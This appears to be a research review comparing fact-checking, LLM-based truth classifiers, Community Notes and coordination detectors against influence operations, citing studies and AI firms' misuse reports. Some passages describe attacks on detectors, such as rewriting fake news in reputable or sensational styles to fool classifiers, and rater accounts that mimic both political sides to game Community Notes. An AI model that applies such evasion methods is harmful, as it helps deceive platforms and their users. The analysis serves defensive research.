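Politicians also spread falsehoods openly, and a coordination detector would miss a senator acting alone who posts one under her own name. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* scored users by how often the public figures they followed had made false statements. Users with higher scores also shared news from less trustworthy sites, whether professional fact-checkers or a politically balanced group of Americans had rated the sites. This is a correlation, and people who like unreliable news may choose to follow such politicians.

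### How far fact-checkers agree

Schroeder and colleagues wanted to avoid a central arbiter of truth, even though they consider professional fact-checkers accurate and consistent. Supporters of judging truth put more weight on that consistency. They argue that if independent professionals keep reaching the same verdict, the verdict reflects more than the opinion of whoever is in charge.

*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations. Software matched 749 Snopes claims to claims at PolitiFact, and both organisations gave the same rating to 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228. They attributed 98 of the differences to the organisations' rating scales, 59 to a difference in focus, and 57 to claims that were similar but not the same. After also adjusting for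 timing, they counted one real contradiction, over a remark attributed to the presidential candidate Ben Carson, as Penn State reported.

Some of the differences they explained away still involve judgement. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "False". PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. Both knew salaries hadn't changed but disagreed about how much credit the claim deserved.

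Critics have sometimes exaggerated such disagreements. In 2017, headlines mocked fact-checkers for giving "completely opposite" ratings to 14 of 70 statements. Poynter (2017) explained that the study behind the headlines had split a five-step scale in two, so neighbouring ratings could count as opposites. No statement was rated entirely true by one site and totally false by the other.

A more serious problem is selection, because only about 6.5% of the articles that Lee and colleagues collected had a match, and claims that both organisations decide to check may be unusually clear-cut. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by using 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking. Three professionals each researched every article and labelled it true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three chose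 the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Their numerical accuracy ratings correlated at 0.69 on average for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

The two studies are compatible. Fact-checkers rarely contradict each other outright on claims they have both chosen to check, but they agree only moderately on the mixed material a platform would send them, and least on politics.

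### Panels of ordinary people

Allen and colleagues also asked whether people with no training could do the same work. They recruited 1,128 Americans online, each of whom rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. They then formed politically balanced panels. A panel of eight people who could see the publisher's name, or twelve who couldn't, agreed with the fact-checkers' average rating about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

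A panel of 26 people who saw the publisher's name rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. This measure, called the AUC, was lower for articles that divided the professionals (74% to 78%) than for those on which they were unanimous (at least 90%).

Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased, a charge that balanced panels help to answer. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* notes that such panels rate the quality of news sites much as professionals do, and also give right-leaning sites lower ratings on average. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* suggests that the wisdom of crowds may not carry over to false stories, because people write them in order to be believed, while the ox whose weight a crowd famously guessed wasn't trying to deceive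 anyone.

### Classifiers that judge style or source

Neither professionals nor panels can read everything, so researchers have tried to automate the judgement. Many early classifiers learned from the wording of articles that people had labelled real or fake. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) recounts a 2018 result in which style distinguished extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78 (F1 combines precision and recall in a score from 0 to 1). For fake news the F1 was only 0.46, because neither a partisan nor a calm style reliably shows whether an article is accurate.

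Language models have made this worse. The same review describes an attack in which a model rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets, reducing the F1 scores of leading detectors by up to 38%. Detectors also flag true news as fake after a model has paraphrased it, so someone who uses a language model to polish an honest report could get it flagged.

Singh (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested small open language models as judges of news articles that had been rewritten to change their style but not their facts. Under the strongest attack, the models did worse than random guessing but were just as confident, so a platform couldn't rely on low confidence to flag the errors. Nearly all the damage came from sensational or emotional rewrites, while sober ones did little harm. In the earlier attack, by contrast, imitating reputable outlets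 was enough, so different classifiers may have learned different shortcuts.

Other systems score the publisher. This method is quick and unaffected by rewording, but Allen and colleagues consider it too coarse, since one outlet can publish both good and bad articles, and people tend to distrust small or new outlets simply because they don't know them. Scoring publishers would also miss the bridge campaign, whose accounts link to accurate articles in the local paper.

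### Checking a claim against evidence

A modern truth classifier looks for evidence about the claim itself. Older systems used a separate program for each step, but a single language model with a search tool can now do every step. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) includes a test claim about the footballer Bernardo Silva, who moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid in 2026. Suppose that in August 2026 someone posts, "City's owners are a disgrace, and Bernardo Silva still plays for them."

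1. **Find a checkable claim.** The system drops the remark about the owners, which is an opinion, and rewrites the rest so that it makes sense by itself: "Bernardo Silva plays for Manchester City."
2. **Retrieve evidence.** It searches for Silva's current club and opens the most relevant results, such as his Wikipedia page. Some systems search a database of earlier fact-checks instead.
3. **Compare.** It checks whether each source supports or contradicts the claim, and whether the source is recent enough. An article from 2025 that puts Silva at City was correct when it appeared, but it can't settle where he plays now.
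4. **Give a verdict.** It labels the claim false and cites the page that names Real Madrid. If the sources had been too weak, it should have answered that there wasn't enough evidence.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. The researchers found the same behavior in other models. Given 50 claims about athletes' former clubs, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of the outdated ones when it had to find the right page among search results, and none when the researchers put the page directly into its instructions.

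### When the evidence does not exist yet

Sometimes there is no decisive evidence to retrieve. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that scientists had created the Covid-19 virus. Facebook considered this false in April 2020 and was deleting posts that made the claim. It reversed that policy on 27 May 2021 because the idea that the virus had come from a laboratory was attracting serious attention. A classifier working in April 2020 should have stopped at the second step and reported that the evidence was insufficient.

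Most tests hide this problem because they use old claims and let the system read pages that appeared later. Lu and Setiawan estimated publication dates for the evidence in AVeriTeC, a standard collection of real claims with human verdicts, and kept only the claims judged clearly true or false. An open model was right 84.4% of the time when given all the evidence, but 78.2% when given only pages known to predate the claim. They attribute about half of the gap to hindsight. Much of the rest arises because many pages had no reliable date, so the stricter test gave the model less to read.

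A model's training data can also include the outcome. When Lu and Setiawan gave the model no evidence, it labelled 42% of the true claims as true. After they replaced names with placeholders, that figure fell to 13%. They interpret this as a sign that the model had been using outcomes from its training data, although a claim without names is also harder for anyone to judge.

Operators can exploit this gap by making claims about the future. If one of the bridge campaign's accounts says the bridge will cut the average journey by ten minutes, a classifier can compare the claim with traffic forecasts, but nobody can verify it until the bridge opens.

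### Accuracy with retrieval

Language models judge claims much more accurately when they can look up evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system that uses a small language model with live web search and reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC. Models that answered from memory scored between 47% and 53%.

Walters and colleagues report the strongest result on recent facts. They asked Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, to judge claims about 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, including job changes, company revenues and drug warnings. Luna was right 55.7% of the time without search and 97.5% with it, leaving out cases where it declined to answer. However, each of these facts has a clear answer in a public record, which is much less common in political argument.

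Choosing facts that have changed also keeps models from answering supposedly new questions with old information, which is a problem in other tests. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from fact-checks published after the models' training and found that models could settle many of them from older information, for example when the claims concerned historical events. Models score much lower from memory when the questions really are new. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro without search correctly answered 74.3% of the questions in an older test of current knowledge, but only 20.5% of those drawn from fresh news.

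Political claims are harder to grade. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. Standard models relying only on their training had an F1 score of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, averaged over the six ratings. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models gained nothing from it and rarely cited a source. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well search better. Menczer, the coordination researcher, co-wrote the paper, so the two approaches share some supporters.

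The best score, 0.90, came from giving a model summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was nearly always among those supplied, so the score mostly measures how well a model can find and copy an existing judgement. That would be useful against a recurring falsehood, but it can't help with one that no fact-checker has examined.

Fast-moving events are still difficult to fact-check automatically. In June 2025, many users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, about footage and rumours from the war between Israel and Iran. Chopra (2025), in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*, reported on an investigation that found its answers inaccurate and contradictory. Such mistakes can do harm. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people believed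 true headlines less after a model had wrongly labelled them false.

### Errors by language and political side

Influence operations target countries all over the world, so a truth classifier has to work in many languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tested eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. The models performed best in English, with an average lead of 0.046 in AUC (where 1 is perfect). For the two smallest models, the lead was 0.116 and 0.130. The study's proposed correction closed about three-quarters of the gap. Looking up earlier fact-checks doesn't avoid the problem, because *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that most models were also worse at matching claims to existing fact-checks in languages other than English.

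The political pattern is harder to interpret. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models with search mostly cited reliable sources, but that those sources leaned left. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service. Both were more likely to call posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts. The models may be biased, or those accounts may post more false claims. Earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and politically balanced panels had found the same tendency.

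The two services also often disagreed with each other. Their verdicts matched on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false. Grok agreed more often with professional fact-checkers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures from the same research team showing that Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts for 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%.

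### Notes that opposing raters accept

X also has a system, Community Notes, that leaves the verdict to its users. Volunteers write short notes with sources to add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta, which has ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, has adopted a similar system.

A simple majority would let the larger political side decide, so the algorithm looks for notes that usually opposed raters both like. In its basic form, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

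$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the overall average and *i*<sub>u</sub> is how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*<sub>u</sub>, which the algorithm estimates from past ratings, and *f*<sub>n</sub> is how far the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The note's helpfulness score, *i*<sub>n</sub>, is what remains after accounting for these terms. X displays the note if that score is high enough. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the algorithm receives no information about politics, but that the viewpoint number closely matches political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

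Suppose 80 right-leaning raters (*f*<sub>u</sub> = 1) and 20 left-leaning raters (*f*<sub>u</sub> = −1) judge two notes, *μ* is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. All the right-leaning raters and none of the left-leaning raters find note A helpful, so 80% of all raters do. Three-quarters of each group find note B helpful.

| | Right-leaning average | Left-leaning average | Share of all raters | *f*<sub>n</sub> | Helpfulness score *i*<sub>n</sub> |
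|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |

More raters support Note A, but the formula attributes all of that support to viewpoint and doesn't count it towards the note's score, so Note B scores higher. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it.

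The notes that pass have a good record of accuracy, although agreement across the divide isn't the same as truth. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The system also provides a check on claims of partisan bias, because it doesn't use professional fact-checkers. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that it had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

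The main weakness of Community Notes is coverage. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Volunteers or AI writers had proposed notes on 15.6% of them, and X had displayed notes on 3.3%. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged about half to be true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming that a questioned post was accurate, but X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading, so the system doesn't help readers who wrongly doubt a true post.

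### What AI-written notes have changed

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose Community Notes, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested this arrangement. AI programs wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. By June, a single program, the Community Writer, produced 52%.

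Those later figures come from Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the program. They report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI began writing notes. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the starting point may have been low, since Indicator describes research in which volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok's launch. Still, the AI notes did not just replace human ones, since 42% of posts with a displayed note had proposals only from AI. Another 30% had proposals only from people.

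The Community Writer is also selective. Over 28 days in June, its largest feed contained 682,889 posts that users had questioned in some way. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and 946 of those posts ended up displaying one of its notes.

Li and Bakker provide a more independent test. Between November 2025 and January 2026 their own program published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes, though the preference was weakest on the right. But X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the AI notes usually arrived later because X releases posts to the programs only after enough users have questioned them.

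The same delay slows AI notes. On the 814 posts that received both kinds of note, people had written 66% of theirs before the AI note arrived. The Community Writer does better. Its note came first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. But half of the posts in its largest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived, and every note still has to wait for people to rate it.

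Relying on raters also gives an operation another target. Allen and colleagues warn that when any user can flag content, coordinated accounts can flood the system with false reports. Community Notes makes this harder by requiring support from raters on both the left and the right. An operator could try to get around that by running some accounts that rate like left-leaning users and others that rate like right-leaning users, then having them all endorse the same note. To catch those accounts, X would need to detect that they were coordinated.

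## Whether influence operations depend on false claims

Fact-checkers, truth classifiers and Community Notes can only act on false or misleading claims, so the share of an operation's posts that contain such claims limits how much they can catch. If that share is 6%, even a perfect classifier will miss the other 94% of posts. Gleicher assumed the share was low when he argued for Facebook's policy, but academic researchers had already begun measuring it, mostly in tweets from the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind the Louisiana hoax.

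The answer depends on what counts as false. The bridge campaign could use four kinds of post:

- **A false claim.** "The council has already voted for the toll."
- **A true but misleading claim.** The accounts share every accurate report of a crash on the old road and never mention that crashes are becoming rarer.
- **An opinion.** "Three dollars is a fair price for getting home on time."
- **Somebody else's sincere post.** A real resident complains about the traffic, and the 2,000 rented accounts like and share the complaint until everyone in the city has seen it.

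A truth classifier can catch the false claim by checking it against the council's minutes. To catch the crash reports, it would have to judge the impression they leave, which is much more open to dispute than any single report. The opinion contains nothing it can check, and the resident's complaint is honest, so flagging it would punish the wrong person.

### What the Internet Research Agency posted

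Yin, Roscher and colleagues (2018), in *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll*, examined about 209,000 links that 556 of the agency's accounts tweeted between January and November 2016. They compared these with links from 1,952 politically engaged accounts, which had tweeted about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton at least twice, and from 1,344 randomly chosen accounts. They sorted the links by website, using existing lists of local outlets, national outlets and "junk news" sites, which are known for false, extremely biased or otherwise unreliable material.

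| Share of links leading to | Agency accounts | Politically engaged accounts | Random accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 30% | 1.9% | 0.33% |
| National news | 11% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Junk news | 6% | 4% | 0.4% |

The remaining links went to places such as YouTube, social media posts and foreign news sites. Junk news made up about one in eight of the agency's links to American news. It was only 1.5 times as common among the agency's links as among those of politically engaged users, so a classifier that flagged everyone who shared it would flag many ordinary partisans. Local news was a much stronger clue because it was about 16 times as common among the agency's links as among those of the same users.

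Looking for false claims could find a larger share of accounts than of posts, because one false post can draw attention to an account. Of the agency's accounts, 51% shared at least one junk link. The weekly total of these links rose from fewer than 500 to as many as 2,000 shortly before the election. The remaining accounts shared none. Yin and colleagues think these accounts may have been building a reputation for later use, or that carefully chosen stories from reliable outlets may already have served their purpose.

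The main limit of this study is that it graded websites rather than claims. The agency's most frequent junk source was Breitbart, but a particular Breitbart article may be accurate. A tweet can also misrepresent the reliable article it links to. The researchers left out tweets without links.

Farkas and Bastos (2018), in *IRA Propaganda on Twitter*, coded 2,501 tweets by hand and found rumours or conspiracy theories in 148, or about 6%. The match with the junk news figure is probably a coincidence, because they defined a rumour as a claim without a source, and such a claim may be true. One researcher did all the coding, and the tweets came from searches for particular events, such as the Brexit referendum, so they aren't a representative sample. The database also held no images or videos.

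In *Russian Trolls and Fake News*, Jensen (2018) looked for false information about policy in tweets from the last weeks of the 2016 campaign. He used a topic model, which groups posts by the words that tend to occur together. None of the 26 topics featured terms for policy areas such as trade or health care. The largest topics portrayed Clinton as corrupt and Trump as a fighter against the establishment. Jensen concludes that the agency was targeting people's political identities, and he doubts that aggressive fact-checking would have solved the problem. He adds that Americans were already saying much of what the accounts amplified.

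However, lists of words can't show whether a post was true. One of Jensen's largest topics included the claim that the polls were rigged, which is a factual claim even though it isn't about policy. Some of the agency's other material had no political content, and Cirone and Hobbs suggest that large amounts of it could distract people from campaign messages.

### Real news, chosen to alarm

Most of the agency's local news came from accounts that posed as city news outlets, with names such as KansasDailyNews. Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues studied 38 of them in *Inauthentic Newsfeeds and Agenda Setting in a Coordinated Inauthentic Information Operation*. These accounts were largely automated and reposted real headlines from local papers and television stations. Accounts of this type produced 26% of the agency's English-language tweets in 2016.

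The researchers tested whether the accounts gave a fair sample of the news. For each account and month, they identified the outlets it was copying and collected those outlets' own tweets. They labelled 1,000 tweets by hand for whether they depicted unrest, such as crime, failing institutions or danger to a particular group, then trained a classifier on these labels. They applied it to 268,000 tweets from the fake outlets and 1.13 million from the real ones.

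Over the whole period, the odds that a tweet depicted unrest were 34% higher for the fake outlets than for real ones. They were 10% higher before August 2016 and 100% higher from then on. Suppose that 30 of every 100 tweets from a real outlet depicted unrest, which is odds of 3 to 7. Doubling the odds gives 6 to 7, or about 46 tweets in 100. The city would look more violent to someone who followed the fake outlet, even if all 46 tweets were accurate.

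This comparison is fairly convincing because it uses the same outlets in the same months, so the agency can't just have been copying from sensational papers. The difference also came from stories about human conflict, not storms or accidents. But the unrest category was broad enough to include a tweet asking whether parents should watch a presidential debate with their children, so part of the increase may come from the accounts choosing more election news.

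A truth classifier would have passed nearly all of this material. A coordination detector that looks for shared links might have worked poorly too, because each account copied its own city's news. The accounts' use of the same automation tools was a better clue, although marketers use those tools too.

The agency also fabricated stories. A group of its accounts that researchers call "Fearmongers" spread a hoax about poisoned turkeys around Thanksgiving 2015, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. But the agency's campaign was only one operation, and academics know it unusually well because Twitter published its tweets. *Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) catalogues 76 foreign efforts between 2013 and 2019, along with 20 in which governments targeted their own citizens. It lists spreading disinformation alongside promoting propaganda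 and advocating controversial viewpoints, so the mix of these activities may differ a good deal between operations.

### When accurate stories do more harm

Counting posts could understate the importance of falsehoods if a few false posts do most of the persuading. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested this for Covid-19 vaccines in a 2024 study in *Science*. As Allen (2025) explains in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, they ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine content changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links on about 233 million American Facebook users.

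The calculation multiplies each link's persuasive effect by its audience. In outline,

$$\text{impact} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j v_j\,e_j$$

where *v*<sub>j</sub> is the number of views of link *j*, *e*<sub>j</sub> is the change in one viewer's intention, and *N* is the number of users. Suppose a false story lowers intention by 0.5 percentage points and gets 1,000 views, while an accurate but alarming one lowers it by 0.2 points and gets 100,000 views. Before dividing by *N*, the totals are 500 and 20,000, so the accurate story does 40 times as much damage.

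CIDRAP's *Study* reports that links flagged by fact-checkers were more persuasive when people saw them, but few people did. The flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One widely seen example of the unflagged content was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died after being vaccinated. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts this kind of factual story with a false post about microchips in the vaccine.

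The best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were bad for people's health, according to Vaccine Nation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. Whether the story was false no longer predicted its effect once the researchers accounted for this. MIT Sloan (2024) describes an exploratory estimate that up to three million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content.

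The 46-fold gap is between flagged and unflagged stories, and the unflagged group includes falsehoods that fact-checkers never examined. If Facebook showed posts to fewer people after fact-checkers had flagged them, some of the gap exists because fact-checking worked. The experiments measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. The estimate also covers only links, not memes or ordinary text posts.

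The study wasn't about influence operations either. The *Tribune* is a real newspaper, and a coordination detector should ignore readers who share its articles on their own initiative. But judging by the result, an operator who wanted to discourage vaccination would probably achieve more by promoting the *Tribune* article than by inventing a story about microchips.

### Invented news from Bangladesh

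Language models have made false claims easier to invent, and some operators rely on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. In the case with the most falsehoods, one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to produce Bengali-language news in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image-generation prompts. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories.

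The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator planned to turn them into livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok for rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. It found matching videos on several channels but could not identify every channel that had published the output. It saw no evidence of a wider audience.

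A truth classifier would have many false claims to catch here, but it would have to transcribe speech and work in Bengali instead of English, and it may find no evidence about an invented event. Anthropic needed neither kind of detector, because the operator had asked Claude to fabricate news in its own requests.

### Slant and borrowed credibility at Russian state media

Other operators in the same report mixed invented and real material. A French advertising agency used Claude to slant real stories for about 70 fake news sites, and a commercial platform aimed at Malaysia produced invented dossiers and artificial views.

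The mixture is hardest to separate in four accounts whose users worked as news desks for Russian state media. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles. The same person amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Another user, a contractor, wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik and for a supposedly independent Telegram channel. A third, employed by a state-owned outlet, prepared captions and scripts for live television from sources that included Russia's foreign intelligence service and Defence Ministry.

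A truth classifier could in principle catch the claims about Sandu. It would have much more trouble with an accurate poll that an editor had selected and framed to make her look weak. Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, let alone what share was false.

These operators also interfered with the evidence that a truth classifier depends on. They passed stories through a chain of outlets so that each outlet seemed to confirm the others. A system that finds five articles supporting a claim may rate it as well established, even though the same operation produced all five. In one case linked to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

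A coordination detector might flag the outlets for repeatedly publishing the same stories, but news organisations routinely republish one another's work. It would also have to handle outlets such as Sputnik, whose ownership is publicly known. The deception lay in channels that concealed their connections and in claims that seemed to have several independent sources.

### Real concerns about data centres

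The Chinese operators who posted about data centres needed to invent very little. In this campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", they also asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting about electricity auctions. Their argument about household bills is partly a factual claim, but OpenAI doesn't call it false. It says the operators exploited existing public concerns and hid who they were. OpenAI's business depends on data centres, so it isn't neutral in the debate.

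A second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", mostly produced comments and cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy. The accounts that posted them were linked to others on X whose supposed owners said their ChatGPT data had been stolen and their lives had suffered. OpenAI says these allegations were entirely false and that its models did not write the posts. An outside truth classifier could not easily have confirmed that the allegations were false, because only OpenAI can check its own systems and the complaints were presented as personal experience.

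The behaviour of the accounts was easier to examine. Members of both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X suspended these accounts without OpenAI's involvement.

In August 2026 X announced a larger takedown after finding about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which posted about data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Those 200 accounts argued that data centres were raising household bills and straining the power grid, and that ordinary people were subsidising wealthy companies. Data supports many of these concerns, and X called the debate legitimate. The headline of TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) describes the fears as ones "that many Americans already share".

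X gave no details about the operators, their links to China or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. A Clemson University researcher found that most of the accounts X blamed had received no engagement, as Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*.

A defender who judged these posts by their content would have to treat them the same as identical posts from real Americans worried about their bills, because only evidence about the accounts can distinguish the two.

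### What each detector could have caught

The last two columns of this table assume a detector that makes no errors and can see the public posts, but not payments or chatbot conversations. "Unknown" means the investigators left the point open or did not report on it.

| Operation | False claims | Fake accounts | Payment | Bought popularity | Truth classifier | Coordination detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
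| Internet Research Agency, 2016 | Some, including hoaxes; exact share unknown | Yes | Yes, employees | Unknown | A small part of the output | Many accounts; the city news accounts are harder |
| Bangladesh fake news | Nearly everything | Unknown on social media | Unknown | Unknown | Much of it, where evidence exists | Possibly, if the channels shared videos |
| Russian state-media desks | Some; share unknown | At least one channel posing as independent | Yes, staff and a contractor | Unknown | The fabricated claims, but not the slant | Possibly the repeated stories, which resemble ordinary republishing |
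| Data Center Bandwagon | None reported on data centres | Likely | Probably, for government clients | Unknown; a work report discussed Facebook adverts | Little or nothing | Yes, if the accounts shared links or hashtags |
| Tech and Tariffs, with linked accounts | Yes, about stolen ChatGPT data | Likely | Unknown | Unknown | The data claims, if OpenAI's evidence is available | Yes, from shared targets and timing |
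| X's 200 data-centre accounts | None reported | Yes, according to X | Unknown | Unknown | Little or nothing | Probably; the signals are unknown |

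## Which detectors have done better on known campaigns

Unlike the detectors in that table, real ones make mistakes, and researchers measure how often by testing them on operations that a platform has already removed. None of the comparisons that follow ran a coordination detector and a fact-checker on the same campaign, though that would be the obvious test. Burghardt, Chen and Lerman (2024) came closest in *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames*. They linked accounts on X that used the same three or more hashtags in the same order, in posts about the 2022 French election and a military exercise in the Philippines. They had GPT-3.5 describe each group's goals and tactics, but didn't check whether the groups' claims were true.

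Other researchers have compared how accounts behave with how they write, which is a different question but a related one.

### Behaviour against wording on Reddit

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. In 2018, Reddit named 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency. Most had no activity left to study, but 99 had enough. The researchers studied these alongside 11,965 ordinary users.

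They summarised each account's behaviour as a policy, a table of how likely the account was to take each action in each situation. There were 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagreed, and six actions, such as starting a thread or waiting for a reply. The simplest way to infer a policy is to count:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}$$

Here *N*(*s*) is how often the account was in situation *s*, and *N*(*s*,*a*) is how often it then took action *a*. If an account received 20 hostile replies and started a new thread after 15 of them, that entry is 0.75. A more elaborate method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains one model to imitate the account while a second model learns to distinguish the imitation from the original. GAIL helps with situations the account rarely met.

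Each policy is a list of 72 numbers. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, learned to separate the trolls from ordinary users by these numbers. Another classifier learned from embeddings of the same accounts' posts.

The researchers scored both with macro-F1. For one group, F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary users. Suppose a classifier examines 100 of each and flags 80 of the trolls and 10 of the ordinary users. Its precision on trolls is 80/90 and its recall is 80/100, so its F1 for trolls is 84%. Its F1 for ordinary users is 86%, so its macro-F1 is 85%.

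| What the classifier saw | Best behavioural score | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 actions | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| First 50 actions | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 94.9% | 91.2% |

Each test used the 99 trolls and 99 ordinary users with histories of similar length, so the final gap of 3.7 points is about seven accounts. The gap after three actions is about 34 accounts, which is much harder to dismiss. Three posts give a text classifier very little to read, but the accounts' behavior often differed from the start. Trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while new ordinary users tended to reply to other people.

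In a noise test, Schneider and colleagues replaced some of each account's actions with random ones. The counting method's score fell from 94.4% to 93.4% with 10% replaced, and to 90.9% with 40% replaced, so the method can cope with incomplete or garbled records. An operator trying to escape detection would imitate ordinary users instead of acting at random. The researchers came closer to testing this when they simulated hijacked accounts. When the first half of an account's history came from an ordinary user, detection based on behaviour scored almost the same as detection based on text (86.1% and 86.6%). The behavioural classifiers also consistently missed three real trolls, whose accounts mostly replied to other people.

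### Recognising a writer is not checking a claim

The text classifier in this comparison used embeddings, which capture subject and style, so it learned what the agency's accounts tended to write about and how, not whether their posts were true. It could recognise a troll who posted only accurate news. A truth classifier would probably have found fewer of these accounts if their Reddit posts resembled the agency's tweets, but the researchers didn't test one.

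The behavioural classifier isn't a coordination detector either, because it judges each account alone. It also uses some text, since three of the six actions are replies that agree, disagree or do neither, and a language model sorted these from their wording. The text probably made little difference, because a simpler record of only actions and pauses scored about the same after ten actions.

The trolls were active between 2015 and 2018, before operators could use language models to write their posts. The result is good evidence that these accounts could be identified early by their behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether defenders should now look for coordination or falsehood.

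### Campaigns missing from the training data

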